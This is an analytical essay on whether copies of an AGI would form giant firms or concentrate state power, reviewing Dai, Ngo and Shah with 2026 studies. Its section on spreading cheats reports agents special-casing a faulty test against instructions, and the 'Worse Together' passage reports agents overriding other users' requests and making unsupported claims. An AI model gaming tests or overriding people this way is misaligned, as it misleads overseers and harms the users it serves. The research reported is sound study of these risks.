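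Dai thought AGI could go wrong in many separate ways, so most kinds would be unsafe whether or not they were agentic. Only a few designs might be both feasible and safe, and some of those might well be agentic. Making an AGI less agentic could therefore do little good, or even lead developers away from a design that would have worked.

To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose AGI can go wrong in three independent ways, one of them agency, each with a probability of one half. The chance of avoiding all three is 12.5%. Halving the risk from agency raises it to 18.75%. Ngo could fairly call that safer, while Dai could reply that disaster would still be likely.

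This dispute stemmed from a disagreement about the burden of proof. Ngo thought that nobody had written even one critical blog post about most of Dai's other routes to catastrophe, and that almost all arguments about the future fail under scrutiny. He wanted much stronger support for the claim that AI would be more dangerous than anything before it even if it were intent-aligned, meaning it tried to do what a particular person or group wanted. Dai found the claim unsurprising, because the damage civilisation can do to itself has grown with its power. He compared Ngo to someone who, before the nuclear age, cared only about making sure that no bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The comparison is a good argument against treating intent alignment as sufficient, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a collective and a single AGI.

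### A thousand copies and Fermat's Last Theorem

Developers now run large teams of copies. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of copies of one general-purpose model wrote it in Lean, a language for such proofs. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that recorded how each statement depended on others and which ones were ready to prove. The work took 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens, with occasional direction from a researcher.

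*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a repeat with 1,000 copies of an early version of Fable 5.2, without Prove2Me or the researcher's direction. One copy led 999 helpers. They claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database, and finished in 28.7 hours with a third as many output tokens. That is about 19 tokens a second per agent, so the helpers probably spent much of their time reading, or waiting for Lean or instructions. The earlier estimate of 100 tokens a second would be too high for a team like this.

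The second team was about nine times as fast, but the extra copies don't account for all of the speedup. The team also had a newer model, a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. Formal mathematics is also unusually well suited to a collective, because agents can work on separate statements and use Lean to check whether each proof is correct. The result supports Ngo's claim that general models can learn to work together without much help, and that changing how a group is organised can save a failing project. It provides little evidence about the tasks that he thought nobody could divide.

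These teams follow the copying route, and they work best when one agent treats another as a tool. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they exchange well-defined requests and answers, but struggle when they have to treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy, so the teams are still some way from the human-like groups Ngo had in mind.

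Running more copies is also different from having them coordinate. 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese account of the same research, describes an experiment in which agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Copies working independently found 21 flaws, and a coordinated group of 45 found 266 using about four times as many output tokens. Only 12 flaws were found by both. The group also searched much more code, and where both searched the same code, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Coordination seems to have changed where the agents looked more than how efficiently they worked.

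### How cheating spreads between copies

Copies that learn from one another can also learn bad habits. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues warn that errors tolerable in one agent may compound across a network, and that similar agents may fail in the same way at the same time. They also list credit assignment, the problem behind Ngo's worry about retraining, as a reason agents with a shared goal may fail to cooperate.

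In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how one kind of misbehaviour spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to special-case or bypass the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

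In the main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The label was only part of the cause. When an AI reviewer assigned the labels, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents get a working method from the record as well as permission to use it.

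He also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after it started to 30% three rounds later, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on the next problem in the same conversation, but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes.

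Ngo had already written, in the discussion of *Eight claims*, that someone could be confident in one AI system without being confident in 1,000 copies of it working together. He still didn't think this should change alignment research much. Vaid's results are a good reason to think it should at least change how developers test models, because in his experiments the same model, with unchanged weights, behaved very differently alone and with others.

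Training may also make a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model readily copied cheats. He planted the first cheat in most of his experiments and used only programming problems, so the rates in ordinary work could be quite different. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour that seems to have spread through a real group of agents, but notes that the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

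The agents in Vaid's teams all had the same task, but in *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues gave agents different users to serve and a shared resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. When the agents shared a budget, it helped to designate a leader and state priorities clearly, which a human organisation would probably try first.

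## Whether AGI would remove the limits on the size of organisations

Wei Dai had argued in June 2019 that companies have much the same problem as Paliskara's agents with separate users. Everyone in a company has their own interests, which limits how large it can grow, and Dai thought AGI would largely remove that limit.

Dai's argument begins with economies of scale, the savings per unit of output that come from producing more within one organisation. A large company can spread the cost of a factory over more sales, and a telephone network becomes more useful as more people join it. Dai adds a less familiar gain from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose one monopoly makes motors for $2 each, and another needs one motor for each fan it builds and has no other costs. At a price of p dollars, customers buy 10 − p fans. The motor company maximises its profit by charging $6, and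 the fan company then maximises its own by charging $8, so they sell two fans and make a combined profit of $12. If they merge, the fan business gets its motors for $2, and the most profitable price for a fan falls to $6. The new company sells four fans and makes $16, so both customers and owners gain.

Companies still stop growing at some point. Dai attributes this to coordination costs, which are what an organisation loses because its members have different aims or information. These costs rise faster than headcount. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so if every pair takes the same effort to coordinate, ten times the staff takes 110 times the effort. Eventually the extra coordination costs cancel the gain from further growth.

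If every worker were a copy of one AGI and intent-aligned to the chief executive, a copy could ask another what it was doing and believe the answer. The company would need few audits or bonuses, because no copy would have a career or a department to put first. Dai thought companies could grow much bigger without such principal-agent problems, the losses that arise when one party acts for another whose interests differ. If efficiency were all that mattered, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.

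Dai expected some governments to notice this too. They might nationalise everything productive and put it under one AGI that answers to a supreme leader or a small, close-knit group. Countries that refused to do the same could fall behind. The AGI in this scenario does exactly what its owners want, and Dai thought that many people who tried to picture the world after aligned AGI had overlooked the possibility.

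A commenter pointed out that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had already said that an AI's parts, unlike employees, need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole, so an AI project could grow without the usual bureaucracy or leaks. Dai recalled Carl Shulman's paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, which considers groups of copied human minds that run on computers and share values. Shulman had argued that a country that allowed such groups might quickly become dominant, and that other countries might then drop their rules against them. Dai thought AGI would take this further, because copies of an AGI can probably specialise and keep the values they share, whereas a company that gives each job to the emulated person who is best at it ends up with many sets of values.

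### How much cost would remain

An invented example shows how much the conclusion depends on the size of the reduction. Suppose that a firm with n workers has a net output per worker of

10 − 100/n − cn.

Each worker produces 10 units, the workers split a fixed cost of 100 units between them, and coordination reduces each worker's output by c units for every person in the firm. Net output per worker is highest when the firm has 10/√c workers.

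| Coordination costs | c | Best number of workers | Net output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human firm | 0.05 | 45 | 5.5 |
| Half removed | 0.025 | 63 | 6.8 |
| Nine tenths removed | 0.005 | 141 | 8.6 |
| 99% removed | 0.0005 | 447 | 9.6 |

If AGI cuts coordination costs a hundredfold, the best size for a firm rises from about 45 workers to about 447. But if only half of those costs come from conflicting aims, removing that half raises the best size to only about 63, which is too small a change to transform the economy. Dai's conclusion therefore depends on AGI removing nearly all coordination costs, including any that don't come from conflicting aims.

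The last column also bears on his forecast about governments. Net output cannot exceed 10 per worker, and a firm of 447 already reaches about 9.6. Merging every such firm into one would add less than 5%, so a government would gain little by nationalising them all. The gain would be larger with stronger economies of scale, such as those of networks.

### Communication among workers who agree

Rohin Shah found Dai's argument "quite compelling" for human-level AGIs that people could align, but he thought it left out the time and effort that communication takes. In his experience of large companies, the problem was that the company's plan, so far as it had one, was too large and complicated for him to understand, not that he was at odds with his employer. Even agents with identical aims could need a great deal of time and effort to explain the whole of such a plan to each other.

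Dai replied with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Whence Scale Diseconomies?* compares a dozen independent firms with a dozen divisions of a single firm. Each division keeps its own accounts, its manager's pay depends on its results, and investors can buy shares that track only that division. The chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating the divisions and otherwise leaves them alone. Dai thought an AGI company could work this way. Most divisions would never need to know the whole plan, and they could still charge each other efficient prices, as the motor and fan makers do after merging.

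In the invented example, at the original value of c, ten separate firms would net 5.5 units per worker, while ten divisions of 45 workers would net about 7.5 if they shared one fixed cost and needed no other coordination with each other. Human companies could apparently make this gain without AGI, and Hanson's puzzle is why they don't.

Hanson's preferred answer was that chief executives won't leave the divisions alone, since their status and pay depend on appearing active. That would support Dai's argument, because an AGI aligned to the company's interests wouldn't interfere for those reasons. Hanson also lists four disadvantages of size identified by the economist Oliver Williamson. Senior managers answer less to shareholders and junior staff, and large firms struggle to offer strong incentives. Both problems would matter much less if everyone had the same aims. But employees also have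 trouble seeing the purpose of what the firm does, and information gets distorted as it passes through layers of management. These problems could occur even among workers who agreed about everything.

Hanson later became more pessimistic about mergers. In *Beware Centralization*, he argues that merging three firms would typically produce one that earned less than the three had separately, even without stupid or corrupt managers, which he calls "theoretically puzzling". Firms with more than 250 employees employed only 55% of America's private workforce in 2020. If economists can't fully explain why firms stay so small, it is hard to be confident that shared aims would let them grow without limit. Dai admitted some uncertainty about this. Hanson had told him that people with perfectly matching values could still coordinate badly, but hadn't answered when Dai asked what else would go wrong.

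Shah raised another drawback of the divisions model. Divisions survive or fail together, unlike independent firms, so the economy loses some of its ability to remove bad management. Dai answered that a company with separate accounts for each division could close one that lost money. This works less well if the division has become the only supplier of something the others need, as Shah had been imagining. Shah guessed that the effect was small, and by the end of the exchange he accepted that principal-agent problems were significantly larger than the other problems.

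He may have conceded too much. Anthropic's agents on Fermat's Last Theorem were copies working on a shared task, yet they failed until they had better records. A problem that doesn't come from conflicting aims can therefore be serious but easy to fix.

In a 2025 interview on Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, the economist Phil Trammell notes that in jobs such as investment banking, an 80-hour week often pays between two and four times as much as a 40-hour one. He thinks this is because the work goes better when one brain holds more of the project. Two copies of an AGI with separate memories would lose some of that benefit, although their owner, unlike an employer of humans, could copy the memories too.

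### Monopoly law, voters and rival states

Shah was more worried about governments than companies, because the law already stops companies from gaining too much power. Dai doubted that this would last. Monopolies now tend to make a country's economy less efficient, so competition with other countries encourages governments to restrain them. If AGI removed the inefficiency, the same competition would encourage governments to let companies merge. Dai also thought that existing law forbids only mergers that might substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly, and combining monopolies from different industries arguably does neither. Shah expected the spirit of the law to prevail, but said he would want to ask a lawyer. Dai conceded that public fear of concentrated power also keeps such laws in place, and that this fear would remain even if monopolies were no longer inefficient.

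A government could put its whole economy under one AGI without needing approval for a merger. Shah thought even this might be acceptable if voters kept long-term control. The danger would come if they lost it, for instance because the government's AI produced propaganda so effective that the government won every election regardless of how it governed. Voters could also lose control without propaganda. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that once AI can replace human labour, a society has less incentive to care about people, and those who already hold power become more entrenched. Trammell similarly suggests that dictatorships may become more stable if rulers no longer need their population's support to produce the equipment that suppresses it.

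Dai compared the pressure between countries to the appeal of central planning in the twentieth century. When it seemed the Soviet economy might outperform the West's, many people in the West wanted to adopt its methods. He noted that the example was also a warning about using theory to predict the future, as he was doing, because many intellectuals had expected planning to work better.

Shah agreed that military competition would create such pressure, but asked what countries were otherwise competing for. An inefficient company goes bankrupt, but an inefficient country usually carries on, and its voters may be content with it. Dai first answered that countries were ultimately competing for influence over how humanity uses the universe. Shah replied that this would drive policy only if governments thought that far ahead and trusted Dai's argument enough to act on it.

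Dai then revised his account to focus on the nearer term. He argued that leaders and voters want their country to have prestige and power, that some governments are already authoritarian and would centralise further anyway, and that others have only weak laws against centralising. A country that resisted and fell far behind would have little say in what followed. This version is more believable because it doesn't rely on governments planning for the distant future. It gives reasons to expect pressure towards centralisation, but it doesn't show that the pressure would overcome the resistance.

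### Ngo's objections

In the comments on *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo doubted that coordination costs would matter much, because differences in intelligence have huge effects among people and would presumably be larger among AGIs. In the invented example, cutting coordination costs a hundredfold raises net output by about 4 units per worker. But a small firm whose AGI produced 15 units instead of 10 would net 10.5 even with ordinary coordination costs, more than the giant's 9.6.

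But the owner of the better AGI can copy it too, and then has both advantages. If AGIs differ greatly in ability, everyone has a stronger reason to use copies of the best one, which leads towards the concentration Dai predicted. Ngo's point is therefore more relevant to which organisation would win than to how large it would become.

His next objection was that nobody could know the AGI was aligned, so people worried about short-term safety would join those worried about long-term safety in opposing giving it all of a country's resources. This doesn't refute Dai, who had assumed alignment, but it makes his scenario less likely. Vaid's results on cheating among copies give opponents another reason to object. However, a government that believes it is losing a race may accept weaker evidence of alignment than it should.

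Ngo added that aligning every copy to the same person makes that person a dictator, "which is often quite a difficult thing to convince people to do." This is a good objection where people have a choice. It is weaker in the authoritarian countries that Dai had mentioned to Shah, and it hardly applies to a company, where employees already expect to follow the chief executive's plans.

Finally, Ngo expected aligned AGIs to create such plenty that countries would have little reason to compete economically. They might still compete militarily, but he doubted that they would devote so much of their economies to weapons that they would need the extra efficiency. This seems the weakest of the four objections, because power is partly relative and a rich country can still fear a richer neighbour. Readers of *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* had a similar argument about coups. One thought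 that seizing power would become less tempting as people came closer to having everything they wanted for themselves. Another replied that factions would still fear that their rivals would destroy them, and that conflicts over identity would become more common.

People might not run out of things to want, either. Trammell imagines an economy whose only consumer good is horses. However many horses its people had, they would be worse off than a middle-class American is now. More of the same goods eventually satisfies people, but new goods, such as an immortality pill, could make them eager for more again. Trammell was discussing how much safety people would give up for consumption, but the point also applies to what they would compete for.

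Material abundance would not make concentrated power harmless. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) accepts that AI might create a superabundant world with unprecedented freedom, but argues that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed the political and economic risks. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) counts control by an AI or a small unelected group as a bad outcome even if everyone is well off.

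Ngo also objected more broadly that Dai relied on abstractions too high-level for anyone to be confident that they would apply, or even make sense, in a world with AGI. He imagined somebody a thousand years ago predicting that instant communication would create such large economies of scale that countries would have to nationalise all their resources. He thought we could do better only by describing our concepts more clearly than that person could have.

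The analogy is good, partly because the imaginary forecaster would have been half right. Faster communication helped companies grow far beyond anything in the Middle Ages, but it didn't force countries to nationalise everything. Dai may likewise be right about the direction of the change and wrong about how far it would go. His concepts are also clearer than the forecaster's. Economists have studied principal-agent problems closely and can observe the size of firms, so researchers can test at least part of his argument.

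Dai did not answer these objections in the thread. In his replies to Shah a year earlier, he had discussed some of the same issues, especially authoritarian governments and the reasons countries compete, but said little about how anyone would verify that the AGI was aligned. Steven Byrnes endorsed Dai's claim about economies of scale in a September 2025 comment on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, but did not address Ngo's objections. A month later Dai still hadn't replied to Ngo, though he had become more cautious about the claim and more worried about its consequences. He wrote in *Wei Dai’s Shortform* that the economics of AGI may favour concentrated power and "defy any good solutions", and listed this among the risks that probably require a pause in AI development lasting decades.

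### Firm size and AI-run companies since 2025

Economists might question Dai's premise that any organisation able to coordinate well enough could benefit from large economies of scale. Trammell says the usual estimate is that specialisation brings large gains up to about the size of a small city or country and roughly none after that. Trade between the United States and Canada, for example, may be worth only a few percent of GDP. If these estimates are right, firms would have little reason to become enormous, even though AGI would let them.

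Trammell suspects that the gains are larger in the long run, because it takes time to invent new specialities after a population grows. He also thinks AI could relieve a coordination bottleneck that has slowed growth all along. Even a slight advantage for larger states might eventually reduce the number of states, just as a slightly useful trait can spread through a species, though he points out that the number of countries has risen since about 1990. He would be very surprised if letting everyone share all their practical knowledge raised output as much as multiplying the population by ten. This view supports Ngo's suspicion that coordination isn't the main thing AGI would change.

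The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came closer to Dai's view in January 2025. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he imagines Google run by a central AI chief executive whose copies replace its 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code and handle every negotiation. The copies have no private interests, and they report what they learn to the centre as internal representations instead of memos, so almost nothing is lost. This would remove much of the communication overhead that worried Shah. Patel gave this picture a 25% chance of being roughly right.

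Patel also expects much larger firms. He follows the economist Ronald Coase, who explained companies as a way to avoid the cost of arranging every task through the market. The less it costs to organise work inside a firm, the larger the firm will grow. But Patel doesn't think one firm will inevitably take over the economy. Internal plans can drift from what customers want, and a firm needs profits and losses from an outside market to correct them. Shah had made a similar point about divisions that no longer face competitors. Patel also expects the principal-agent problem to return at the top, between an AI management that knows everything about the company and shareholders who know almost nothing. Those shareholders would have a practical need to answer Ngo's question of how anyone knows the AGI is aligned.

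By Coase's reasoning, AI could also give companies less reason to do work themselves, if agents can find suppliers, negotiate contracts and check deliveries for almost nothing. *Why Coase Needs Hayek* (2026) makes this argument and describes an experiment that compared ways of dividing work among AI models. When the strongest model managed the others, the work cost four times as much and was worse than when the models bid for tasks in a market. This suggests that a more intelligent manager doesn't necessarily cost less. But it is only slight evidence about companies, because the experiment used different models rather than copies with shared aims, and tested how to assign tasks rather than how to run a business for years.

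Byrnes points out that a limit on the size of firms wouldn't limit the AI economy as a whole, because there can be any number of firms of the most efficient size. AI could therefore transform production even if Dai is wrong about organisations.

The size of AI developers is poor evidence for his argument. They spend billions of dollars on training and spread the cost over every copy and every customer. This ordinary economy of scale would favour large developers even if coordination were as hard as ever. Their staff are also still people with careers to think about. Size has not given any developer a secure lead, either. Trammell observes that each one invests heavily in a better model, then a competitor overtakes it and attracts its customers. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* treats this competition as a protection against concentrated power and opposes measures that would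 reduce it.

Dai's forecast is about companies and countries where copies of an AGI do nearly all the work. The world economy is still far from what he described. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP, and no company earns even 1%.
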